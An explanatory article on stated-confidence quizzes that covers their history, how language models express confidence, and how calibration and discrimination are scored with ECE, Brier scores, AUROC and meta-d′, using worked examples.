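# Stated-Confidence Quizzes: Measuring Whether Language Models and People Know What They Know

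## What a stated-confidence quiz is

A stated-confidence quiz is a set of questions in which each answer comes with a probability that the answer is right. Psychologists developed the method to measure how well people know the limits of their own knowledge. Researchers now also give such quizzes to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each question or statement in the quiz is an item, and a typical item looks like this:

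> True or false: an ice hockey puck fits in a golf hole.
>
> How likely is it that your answer is right? 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 100%

The respondent picks true or false and then picks the probability that this answer is right. Someone with no idea should say 50%, and someone who is certain should say 100%. The scale starts at 50% because anyone who thinks their answer has only a 30% chance of being right should switch to the other one. Some quizzes use a scale from 0% to 100% instead. The statement about the puck is true. *Calibrated Estimates*, a web page with a short quiz of this kind, gives 3 inches for the puck and 4.25 inches for the hole.

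### One answer and a hundred answers

Suppose a respondent answers "false" to the puck item with 70% confidence, and the answer is wrong. A person who says 70% expects to be wrong three times in ten, so one wrong answer doesn't prove that the number was wrong. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the experiments up to that time, makes the same point about a single false proposition given .7, but adds that something is wrong with a judge's numbers if the judge gives .7 to 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 turn out true.

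The quiz needs many items with known answers. The person running it collects an answer and a probability for each item, marks the answers, and groups those with the same or nearly the same probability. They then compare the share of correct answers in each group with the stated probability. Plotting the share correct against the stated probability gives a calibration curve, which runs along the diagonal for a perfectly calibrated respondent.

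You can also do a quick check without grouping the answers, by adding up the stated probabilities to get the number of right answers the respondent expected. For example, if a respondent gives ten answers, three at 100%, two at 90%, two at 70% and three at 50%, the sum is 3 + 1.8 + 1.4 + 1.5 = 7.7. If only five are right, the respondent expected 2.7 more than that, and the overconfidence (mean confidence minus the share of right answers) is 77% − 50% = 27 percentage points.

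A quiz needs many answers at a given confidence level to distinguish overconfidence from bad luck. If a respondent who is right 80% of the time when stating 80% confidence gives ten answers at that level, there is about a one in three chance that seven or fewer will be right. With a hundred answers, the chance that seventy or fewer will be right is only about one in a hundred. Getting 70% right is therefore much evidence of overconfidence only with the larger number of answers.

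The answers to a hundred-item quiz are spread across the confidence scale, so each confidence level has only a small group of answers. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a respondent who is right 35% of the time when saying 20%, and 70% of the time when saying 80%. Their preliminary results suggested that this respondent could have as much as a 50% chance of looking perfectly calibrated on a 100-item test. A quiz of that length will expose large calibration errors but can easily miss moderate ones.

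### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination both matter, and a respondent can have either without the other. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of right answers. For example, when a calibrated respondent gives answers at 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, even if the stated probabilities are all too high or too low.

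Someone who knows nothing about any of a hundred items can toss a coin for each and write 50% every time. About fifty answers will be right, so the calibration is as good as it can be, but the numbers don't help anyone tell which answers are right. Similarly, a respondent who usually gets three quarters of such items right can write 75% next to every answer and come out calibrated. Lichtenstein and colleagues worried that training could encourage this, since a trainee can learn to repeat the overall success rate and get an excellent calibration result that carries no information about any single item.

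A respondent who writes 60% next to every right answer and 55% next to every wrong one has perfect discrimination but poor calibration. Anyone who knew of this habit could use the percentages to separate the right answers from the wrong ones. But the percentages are far from accurate, since all of the answers marked 60% are right and none of those marked 55% are.

The second respondent's numbers are much more useful than the coin tosser's. If the habit is stable, someone else can relabel the numbers, reading 60% as "certainly right" and 55% as "certainly wrong". The coin tosser always says 50%, so relabelling those answers can't provide any information. Lichtenstein and colleagues note that relabelling works only if the new questions are as hard as those used to measure the habit, and that respondents who suspect others are adjusting their numbers may start adjusting them too.

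Ideally, a respondent has both properties. Suppose a respondent to a 100-item quiz is certain of fifty answers and gets them all right, then tosses a coin for the other fifty, states 50% confidence in each, and gets twenty-five right. The respondent has 75 right answers and a mean confidence of 75%, and a reader can tell from the stated confidence exactly which answers to trust.

### Where the method comes from

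Lichtenstein and colleagues trace the idea to weather forecasting. In 1906, W. Ernest Cooke, Government Astronomer for Western Australia, argued that forecasters should attach a number to each forecast to show how confident they were in it. He tried this on 1,951 predictions. Of those he marked "almost certain to be verified", 98.5% came true, compared with 93.8% of those given his middle mark and 78.7% of those he marked "doubtful". His marks were not probabilities, so we can't tell whether he was calibrated, but they did discriminate between more and less likely forecasts.

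In the 1960s the idea reached educational testing, where the problem was guessing. Massengill and Shuford (1966), in *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*, worked out a student's best strategy under the usual ways of marking a test. With one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, the student should never skip an item and always choose the option that seems more likely. A student who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure therefore tick the same box, so the examiner cannot tell them apart.

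The standard "correction for guessing" on a true/false item takes away a point for a wrong answer and gives zero for a skipped one. A student with probability *p* of being right then expects *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points from answering. This is never negative when *p* is at least one half, so the student still loses nothing on average by guessing.

The remedy was to have students write down the probability itself. Massengill and Shuford credit several people with independently finding ways to score such answers so that students get the best expected result only by reporting the probability they actually hold. They name Masanao Toda in Japan, van Naerssen and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti in Europe, and Roby in the United States. Shuford, Albert and Massengill brought this work together in 1966. On their account, the method gave more information, because a ticked box carries at most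 a few bits while a probability can take almost any value on the scale. De Finetti wrote in 1965, "Partial knowledge exists. To detect it is necessary and feasible," as quoted in *Objective Assessment of Subjectivity* (2004), a paper on marking students by their degrees of certainty.

Psychologists had meanwhile begun to study the probabilities for their own sake. In 1957 Joe Adams told his subjects that about *p* per cent of the responses they made with confidence *p* should be correct, which is the definition of calibration. A year later he and P. A. Adams gave people pairs of words to classify as synonyms, antonyms or unrelated. Fourteen subjects saw their own calibration curves after each of five sessions, and thirteen of them had a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy on the last day than on the first. The average gap fell by 48%, while it grew by 36% among six others who got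 no such feedback.

Hardly anyone noticed the Adamses' work. Lichtenstein and colleagues found only one further study of this kind in over ten years, a 1962 study of clinical psychologists and students, and none of the later authors in their review had cited the Adamses. Lichtenstein and colleagues' own experiments in the 1970s, which used general-knowledge items much like the one about the puck, made the quiz a standard instrument. *Calibration of probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1982) later brought the review up to 1980. The most common finding was overconfidence.

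Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, found that training improved people's calibration, but the improvement carried over only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of their subjects seemed to need no training.

Trainers took up the method anyway. The consultant Douglas Hubbard uses true/false quizzes to teach managers and analysts to estimate. His book *How to Measure Anything* has an appendix, *Calibration Tests (and Their Answers)*, with items such as "Napoleon was born on the island of Corsica" (true) and "Mars is always farther away from Earth than Venus" (false). Better evidence that training helps comes from forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training in probability judgment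 improved forecasters' accuracy by 6 to 11% over untrained ones in each of four years. Accuracy was measured with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome.

Language models have played the same training games. *REHEARSE* (2025) has a model play fifty rounds of the Credence Calibration Game, then includes the record of its answers, confidences and scores in its next prompt. In a representative game, LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, got 65% of the rounds right with a mean confidence of 83%.

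### What a language model does with a question

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After the puck item and the word "Answer:", it might assign 0.80 to "True", 0.18 to "False" and the remaining 0.02 to everything else. A separate step, called sampling, then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next token. Sampling usually involves chance, so the same model can answer "True" in one run and "False" in another.

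How much chance is a matter of a setting, the temperature *T*. The model first gives each token *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ (a logit), and the probabilities follow from

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

Suppose a model can choose between only two tokens, with a probability of 0.80 for "True" and 0.20 for "False" at *T* = 1. The same scores give about 0.94 and 0.06 at *T* = 0.5, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at *T* = 2. As *T* approaches zero, the model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Whoever runs a quiz has to record the temperature because it changes how often the model gives each answer, even though the underlying scores stay the same.

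In the first and longest phase of training, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. The penalty in this phase is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. On average, that penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so this phase pushes the model somewhat towards calibration from the start, at least in its predictions about text.

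A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a quiz question with another quiz question. Post-training, which turns it into an assistant, commonly includes reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developer adjusts the model towards answers that people, or a second model trained on people's judgments, rate highly. This trains the model for high ratings rather than accurate probabilities. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites Xie and colleagues (2026) for the view that training on example texts tends to produce calibrated confidence, while methods that optimise a reward cause overconfidence.

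A model's confidence can therefore be measured in two ways. The first is to ask the model how sure it is. If it writes "90%", that is its verbalised confidence. The second is to read the token probability, such as the 0.80 on "True" in the example above, which an experimenter can do if the developer gives access to it. The two need not agree. The "90" is itself a token sampled from a distribution in which "80" and "95" also had some probability.

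Token probabilities and stated confidence can also be about different things, as Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) explain in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. Token probabilities are spread over the different ways of wording a claim. If a model could phrase a correct answer in twenty ways, each phrasing may have a low probability even when the model would hardly ever give a different answer. Stated confidence is about the claim itself, just as a person who thinks a vaccine will probably work is uncertain about the vaccine and not about the word "vaccine". True/false items avoid most of this difficulty, since there are few ways of writing "True".

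Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, a model from OpenAI, to state its confidence in its arithmetic answers as a percentage, such as 61%. Its stated confidence stayed moderately calibrated on kinds of problems it had not been trained on. To their knowledge, no earlier model had expressed calibrated confidence in its own answers in plain language. The approach works with any model that produces text, and users can ask for a confidence level without access to the model's internals.

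### Why it matters whether 90% means 90%

People use stated confidence to make decisions. Suppose a firm uses a model to answer customers' questions and has staff check every answer with a stated confidence below 90%. If 1,000 answers stated at 90% go out unchecked, the firm expects about 100 to be wrong. But if the model is right only 70% of the time when it states 90%, about 300 are wrong, and the firm has no warning.

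Lichtenstein and colleagues cite work by von Winterfeldt and Edwards showing that in most real decisions, fairly large errors of this kind make little difference to the expected gain. The exceptions are decisions near a threshold and decisions with very large stakes. Their example is a doctor choosing between two treatments, the first of which is better if the probability of condition A is at least 0.4. A doctor who says 0.45 when the correct figure is 0.35 will pick the wrong treatment. The firm's 90% rule is a threshold of the same sort.

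Recent tests do not show that models' stated confidence can generally be trusted. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested fifteen models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, at 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score among the models. Five models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the score a respondent would get by guessing blindly among four options and stating 25% confidence each time.

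Discrimination can fail too. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares a model's confidence in an answer presented as its own with its confidence in the same answer presented as the user's. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when they were presented as the user's and as high as 60% when they were presented as the model's. Confidence in right answers was hard to distinguish from confidence in wrong ones.

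*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* reports the strongest finding. For five of the six frontier models in the study, stated confidence either did not help predict whether an answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence differed greatly between models, and these differences were very stable, so a reader who saw only the number would have learned more about which model produced it than about whether the answer was right. The task, judging a writer's age from the text, was narrow, and a model with little ability at a task has little basis for confidence. Stated confidence may well be more informative on general-knowledge questions. But a user sees the same "90%" either way, and only a quiz on the relevant kind of question can show how informative it is.

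## Scoring the answers

Suppose a person or a language model answers fifty true/false items, giving ten answers at each of five confidence levels. The calibration table lists how many answers were right at each level.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Confidence minus share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0 points |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 0 points |
| 70% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 10 points |
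| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 20 points |
| 100% | 10 | 9 | 90% | 10 points |
| All (mean 74%) | 50 | 33 | 66% | 8 points |

All the usual scores start from this table, so they are only as reliable as the marking. Marking is easy for true/false items but not for free text. Cacioli (2026) reports in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that an automatic marker missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's because it didn't recognize right answers inside longer sentences. Correcting the marks raised the models' accuracy by 2.7 to 13.3 points and changed their ranking.

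### Overconfidence and expected calibration error

Let *N* be the number of answers, *p*ᵢ the stated probability for answer *i*, and *y*ᵢ the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

mean confidence = (1/*N*) Σ *p*ᵢ = (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0) / 5 = 0.74

accuracy = (1/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ = 33/50 = 0.66

overconfidence = 0.74 − 0.66 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points.

The overconfidence score shows whether a respondent is too confident or not confident enough, but errors in opposite directions cancel. A respondent who says 60% and 80% equally often, but is right 80% of the time when saying 60% and 60% of the time when saying 80%, scores zero even though each stated confidence is off by 20 points.

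The expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by ignoring the direction of each gap. If group *k* has *n*ₖ answers, with mean confidence *f*ₖ and share right *a*ₖ, then

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) · |*a*ₖ − *f*ₖ|

In the example, the gaps are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and the groups are equal in size, so the ECE is 0.4/5 = 0.08. The ECE equals the overconfidence here only because no group is underconfident.

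### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950, needs no groups, because it averages the squared error of each answer:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

A right answer at 90% adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. The five groups in the example add 2.5, 2.4, 2.5, 2.5 and 1.0, for a total of 10.9. Dividing by fifty gives 0.218. The ten answers at 90% add as much as the ten at 50%, even though two more of them were right, because the three wrong answers at 90% account for almost all of that group's 2.5.

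A perfect score is 0, and a respondent who says 50% every time gets 0.25. Someone with the same 33 right answers who wrote 66% next to every answer would get 0.2244. The respondent in the example did only slightly better by varying the percentages.

Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, showed in 1973 how to split the score into three parts. Within a group where every answer has the same stated confidence *f*ₖ, the average squared error is (*f*ₖ − *a*ₖ)² + *a*ₖ(1 − *a*ₖ). The first term is the squared calibration gap. The second is the spread of outcomes within the group, which would remain even if the respondent had stated exactly the right percentage. Averaging over the groups and writing *a* for the overall accuracy gives

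Brier score = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*f*ₖ − *a*ₖ)² − Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*a*ₖ − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

0.218 = 0.012 − 0.0184 + 0.2244

The first part, 0.012, is the calibration error. Relabelling the respondent's 70% as 60%, the 90% as 70% and the 100% as 90% would remove this part and improve the score to 0.206. The second part, 0.0184, is the resolution, which is large when the share of right answers differs greatly between confidence levels. It is subtracted from the score because such differences help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. The third part, 0.2244, is the outcome variance, which depends only on the accuracy and is greatest when half the answers are right.

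The three parts add up exactly to the Brier score when each group contains a single stated value, but not when a group mixes values such as 91% and 99%.

### Why honest reports get the best score

Toda, de Finetti and the others who devised ways to score students' probabilities had found what statisticians now call proper scoring rules: on average, an honest report gets the best score. The Brier score is one of them, and the proof takes two lines. Suppose a respondent believes that an answer is right with probability *q* but reports *r*. The expected score is

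*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = *r*² − 2*qr* + *q* = (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The respondent's choice of *r* doesn't affect *q*(1 − *q*), and (*r* − *q*)² is zero when *r* = *q* and positive otherwise. So only an honest report gets the lowest (best) expected score.

Squaring the distance between the report and the outcome is essential for rewarding honest reports. If the penalty were the distance itself, a respondent with *q* = 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 for an honest 70% and only 0.30 for claiming 100%. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is 0.21 for the honest report and 0.30 for claiming 100%.

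The logarithmic score is proper too. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which is −ln *p* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *p*) for a wrong one. Its expected value is −*q* ln *r* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *r*), and the slope with respect to *r* is (*r* − *q*) / (*r*(1 − *r*)). The slope is negative when *r* is below *q* and positive when *r* is above it, so the expected score is again lowest at *r* = *q*.

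The example contains one wrong answer at 100%, which scores −ln 0, so the respondent's logarithmic score is infinite regardless of the other 49 answers. People running a quiz often avoid this by treating 100% as something slightly lower, but then the result depends on the cap. A cap of 99% gives the example an average of 0.66, which is better than the 0.69 for always saying 50%, but a cap of 99.9% gives 0.70, which is worse. The Brier score hardly changes in either case. The problem mainly affects stated numbers, because a model can easily write "100%", while the formula that turns its raw scores into token probabilities never gives exactly 0 or 1.

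Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that ECE is not a proper scoring rule. In the example, writing the overall success rate, 66%, next to all fifty answers would cut the ECE from 0.08 to 0 but make the Brier score slightly worse.

A proper scoring rule favours honesty only if the respondent wants the best expected score. If the only prize in a class goes to the top scorer, a student may do better to exaggerate, because bold answers can win if they happen to be right, and finishing last is no worse than finishing second. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, similarly point out that people's apparent over- or underconfidence can be the best policy given the rewards they face. Proper scoring rules can serve as training targets for a model, but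 a model that is only taking a quiz gets no reward from its score.

### AUROC

AUROC measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(*p*⁺ > *p*⁻) + ½ P(*p*⁺ = *p*⁻)

where *p*⁺ is the confidence in a right answer and *p*⁻ the confidence in a wrong one. The example has 33 right and 17 wrong answers, which makes 33 × 17 = 561 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 319 of them and the two are tied in 103. The AUROC is therefore (319 + 51.5) / 561 = 0.66. It is a coincidence that the accuracy is also 0.66. For comparison, Steyvers and Peters show a result of 0.778 for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on multiple-choice questions.

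The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a term from radar and signal detection. Each point on the curve plots the share of right answers that reach a given confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers that do. In the example, 16 of the 33 right answers (48%) and 4 of the 17 wrong ones (24%) reach a threshold of 90%. The area under the curve equals the probability above. If confidence carries no information about whether an answer is right, the curve follows the diagonal and the area is 0.5.

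The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Subtracting 10 points from every confidence in the example would leave it at 0.66. Temperature scaling, a correction that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme, would also leave it unchanged if every item has only two options.

### How little a short quiz proves

The largest gap in the example is at 90%, where only seven of ten answers were right. But a perfectly calibrated respondent would get seven or fewer of ten such answers right about 7% of the time. With five confidence levels, one such result is not very surprising.

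The single wrong answer at 100% does show miscalibration, because a calibrated respondent is never wrong when certain. The miscalibration may be slight, though, since someone who rounds 99% up to 100% has about a 10% chance of at least one mistake in ten such answers.

For a group of *n* answers, each with probability *p* of being right, the standard error of the share right is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

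For 100 answers at 80% confidence, the standard error is √(0.16/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points, so a calibrated respondent will get between 72% and 88% of them right about 95% of the time. For the ten answers at 90%, the standard error is 9.5 points. Halving the standard error requires four times as many answers.

Pooling all fifty answers helps, but 8 points of overconfidence is still weak evidence of miscalibration. A calibrated respondent who gave the example's confidence levels would expect 37 right answers, with a standard deviation of 2.8, and would get 33 or fewer about 11% of the time. These calculations assume that the items are independent. If ten of them depend on the same misunderstanding about Roman history, the quiz provides less evidence than fifty independent items would.

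Not every score has a simple formula like this, and the usual substitute is the bootstrap. You draw fifty answers at random from the fifty, allowing repeats, recalculate the score, and do this a few thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the bootstrap interval. Cacioli uses 2,000 draws. In the example, the interval would run from roughly −5 to 21 points for overconfidence and from about 0.5 to 0.8 for AUROC. To compare two models that answered the same items, you draw items rather than answers and calculate the difference between the models each time, because both models tend to find the same items hard.

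### What the grouping does to ECE

ECE also tends to be too high in small samples. Chance moves the share of correct answers above or below the stated confidence, and because ECE ignores the direction of each gap, these deviations add up instead of cancelling. A perfectly calibrated respondent who took the example's quiz, with ten answers at each confidence level, would have an ECE of 0.085 on average. The example's ECE of 0.08 is below that average, so it is not evidence of poor calibration. With a hundred answers at each level, the average would fall to about 0.03.

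The parts of the Brier score have the same weakness. Chance alone would give a calibrated respondent an average calibration error of 0.016, compared with the 0.012 measured. Randomly shuffling the example's fifty confidence levels among the answers would give an average resolution of 0.018, the same as the respondent's. The AUROC of 0.66 is somewhat better evidence, since it reflects whether the more confident answers were more often correct, and only about 3% of shuffles would reach it.

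Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulation. They created a perfectly calibrated classifier whose confidences resembled those of a real image-recognition network, drew samples of 200 answers and calculated the ECE with fifteen groups of equal width. Over a million repetitions, the ECE was systematically large even though the true calibration error was zero. They found that the bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which is a particular problem for anyone trying to show that a model has become well calibrated. They also suggested reading the E as "estimated", because ECE is not a true expectation.

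Grouping can also make the error look too small. Suppose the example's respondent got eight right at 60% and four right at 70%, instead of six at each. With five groups, the ECE is 0.16. If the person running the quiz combines the 60% and 70% answers into one group, that group has a mean confidence of 65% and 60% of its answers are right, so the ECE drops to 0.08 even though the answers are the same. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) distinguishes the same two sources of bias, the grouping itself and the limited number of answers in each group.

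The choice of groups can have a large effect on real results. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions and calculated an ECE of 0.082 with ten groups of equal width, but 0.051 with ten groups containing equal numbers of answers. For Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the ECE rose from 0.115 to 0.145 when they used twenty equal-width groups instead of ten. Both models gave most of their answers at a few round numbers, so moving a boundary slightly could put many answers in a different group.

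Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- Equal-count groups prevent the nearly empty groups whose shares are mostly noise. Roelofs and colleagues found less bias with them than with equal-width groups. They also proposed using as many equal-count groups as possible while the share right still rises with confidence.
- A debiased ECE estimates how much of each group's gap comes from chance and subtracts it. In Roelofs and colleagues' simulations this worked best for perfectly calibrated models, and their own method worked best for miscalibrated ones.
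- Smoothed ECE, which the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) lists among the remedies, has no sharp boundaries. It estimates the share right at 80% from all the answers near 80%, giving the closest ones the most weight. Someone still has to decide how near is near enough.
- A held-out estimate fits a correction to some of the answers and measures how much it improves the score on others. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that a poor correction can only lower such an estimate, so it errs towards missing a calibration error rather than inventing one.

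The best number of groups grows with the number of answers. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive the number that minimises their upper bound on the bias. The bootstrap shows how much the ECE varies, but it does not remove the bias. Each redrawn sample adds its own chance deviations, so the resulting interval is also too high.

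A quiz with five or six fixed confidence levels doesn't require choosing boundaries, because each level can be its own group. If respondents may give any number, answers at 100% are still worth keeping separate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) does this by using ten equal-width groups and an eleventh for answers at exactly 100%.

### Adjusting discrimination for accuracy

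AUROC doesn't depend on the overall level of confidence, but it does depend on how well the respondent knows the subject. Knowing more helps a respondent both answer the questions and judge which answers are right. A respondent who guesses every answer can't tell which guesses are correct.

Signal detection theory, a model from the study of perception, makes this precise. It assumes that each statement gives the respondent some amount of evidence, *x*, that it is true. For true statements *x* follows a bell curve, and for false ones it follows another of the same width with a lower mean. The respondent says "true" when *x* is above some cut-off, and is more confident the further *x* is from it. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is called *d*′, and you can calculate it from the answers:

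*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of true statements that the respondent calls true, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false statements that the respondent calls true. The function *z* is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Someone who judges 66% of the true statements and 66% of the false statements correctly has *d*′ = *z*(0.66) − *z*(0.34) = 0.41 − (−0.41) = 0.82.

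If this respondent's confidence made full use of *x*, the AUROC would be about 0.63. A respondent who gets 90% of both kinds right and also makes full use of the evidence would score about 0.86. The second score is much higher even though both respondents judge their own answers equally well.

Meta-*d*′ is the *d*′ that an ideal respondent would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Since meta-*d*′ and *d*′ have the same units, researchers use the ratio meta-*d*′/*d*′ to measure how much of the available evidence reaches the confidence ratings. Fleming and Lau (2014) explain in *How to measure metacognition* that a ratio of 1 is ideal, while 0.7 means that the ratings lose 30% of the evidence available for the answer.

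The adjustment can reverse a ranking. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave three language models three tasks with two possible answers each, such as deciding whether a sentence came from speech or writing. The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, judging whether sentences were positive or negative, had a higher AUROC but a lower ratio than Mistral-Medium-2508 had on the speech-or-writing task. Servajean and Servajean chose this pair, which differs in both model and task, to illustrate the problem. When they compared models on the same task, AUROC and the ratio mostly gave the same ranking.

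Meta-*d*′ depends on assumptions that a general-knowledge quiz may not meet. Fleming and Lau assume that difficulty stays roughly constant, but quiz items range from trivial to obscure. The earlier respondent who is certain of half the items, gets those right, and tosses a coin for the rest has an AUROC of 0.83, but the meta-*d*′ model's ceiling at 75% accuracy is about 0.71. The example's 0.66 also exceeds its ceiling of 0.63, although with fifty answers this could easily be chance. A ratio above 1 on such a quiz probably reflects the mixture of items more than the respondent.

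The measure also needs a choice between two answers. Cacioli used it on open-ended questions in an earlier version of the study but withdrew it because, without a true/false decision, both *d*′ and meta-*d*′ come from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forces the ratio close to 1. The ratios in Dai and Wang warrant caution because not all their questions were two-choice, and because the formula they print for meta-*d*′ is for an older measure, type 2 *d*′, which Fleming and Lau reject because its assumptions about the shape of the curves are false.

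Cacioli instead measures by what percentage knowing the confidence level reduces the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct. This measure comes from information theory and works for any kind of question. In the example it is about 7%, but randomly shuffling the confidences would also give about 7% on average, so Cacioli subtracts the shuffled average.

Sample size matters at least as much for meta-*d*′. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested seventeen measures on data from human subjects by corrupting some of the confidence ratings. Corrupting 2% of them lowered the measures by an average of 0.35 standard deviations with 50 trials and by 1.04 with 400. No measure had all the properties Rahnev looked for. Servajean and Servajean used at least 10,000 trials per estimate, which is feasible with a language model but not with a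 person.

### Why one score is not enough

A respondent who answers "true" to every item with 50% confidence matches the coin tosser if half the statements are true, with an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. The table compares this respondent with the fifty-answer example, someone who is always certain and gets 39 out of 50 right, and two hypothetical models from Cacioli. Model A's stated confidence is always 90%, and it is right 90% of the time. Model B is right 80% of the time, and its stated confidence is 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong.

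| Respondent | Accuracy | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "true" at 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Fifty-answer example | 66% | 8 points | 0.08 | 0.218 | 0.66 |
| Always certain | 78% | 22 points | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| Model A | 90% | 0 points | 0 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 80% | 8 points | 0.16 | 0.074 | 1 |

The Brier score is the best single number here because it reflects both calibration and discrimination, and respondents can't improve it on average by misreporting their confidence. But it is nearly the same for the fifty-answer example and for the respondent who is always certain, because the always-certain respondent knows more but has worse confidence ratings. Distinguishing the two requires looking at accuracy and the separate parts of the score.

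Model A has the better ECE, and Model B has the better AUROC. Cacioli considers Model B's confidence far more useful because it shows which answers to trust. That is true if someone can check the doubtful answers. Checking every answer below 95% confidence would catch all of Model B's mistakes, but no threshold would separate Model A's mistakes from its right answers. If nobody can check the answers, Model A is the better choice because it makes half as many mistakes.

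## Writing the questions and choosing the answer format

A quiz's result depends on its questions and answer format. The same person or model can look overconfident on one set of questions and calibrated on another, with no change in knowledge or judgment.

### Statements with one clear answer

Every statement in a true/false quiz needs a label that nobody who knows the subject would dispute, but ambiguous wording can make this difficult. *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) gives "Does Hyderabad or Islamabad have more inhabitants?" as a typical question from confidence research. Hyderabad could mean the city in India, which is far larger than Islamabad, or the one in Pakistan, which is much closer in size, so a respondent's confidence depends on which city comes to mind. Naming the country removes this ambiguity, and population questions also need to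 specify a year.

Errors in the answer key hurt confident respondents most. If someone gives a right answer with 95% confidence but the answer key marks it wrong, the Brier penalty for that item rises from 0.0025 to 0.9025. On a quiz where the answer key is wrong for 5% of the questions, a respondent who is always right and always certain would appear 5 percentage points overconfident.

Automatic checks don't catch everything. For *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) built 12,000 questions, most of them from Wikidata, an open database of facts. Their automatic filters removed 92.4% of the raw material. Ten experts then checked the rest by hand and removed another 19% of the subjects.

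The quiz writer should also fix the share of true statements, usually at half. If 70% of the statements are true, someone who knows nothing about the subject can answer "true, 70%" every time and be both calibrated and 70% accurate. If half are true, the same answers are only 50% accurate and overconfident by 20 percentage points.

When respondents give the probability that each statement is true, their average should match the share of true statements, so knowing that share allows another check. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) wrote questions about cases to which exactly one of three labels applies, so a statement naming one label is true one time in three. They tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text. Its average for such statements was 0.38, so its answers leaned towards "yes" by about 5 percentage points.

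The questions should range from easy to hard. If a respondent gets 95 of 100 items right, the AUROC depends on only five wrong answers. If the respondent is nearly guessing on every item, few answers will be given at the upper confidence levels, and the quiz can't test those levels. The mix also affects the overconfidence score, because people tend to be overconfident on hard sets and underconfident on easy ones (the hard-easy effect). Difficulty should not be set by removing the questions that the model under test got right, because the model got all the remaining questions wrong, and any confidence it stated on them counts as overconfidence.

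### Items the model may have seen

A language model learns facts from its training text, so a general-knowledge quiz has to use facts that probably appear there. But if the quiz item itself appears there with its answer, the model may be right and confident because it has learned that answer, and its result is then a poor guide to how it will do on the next question. Items from published books and standard tests carry this risk.

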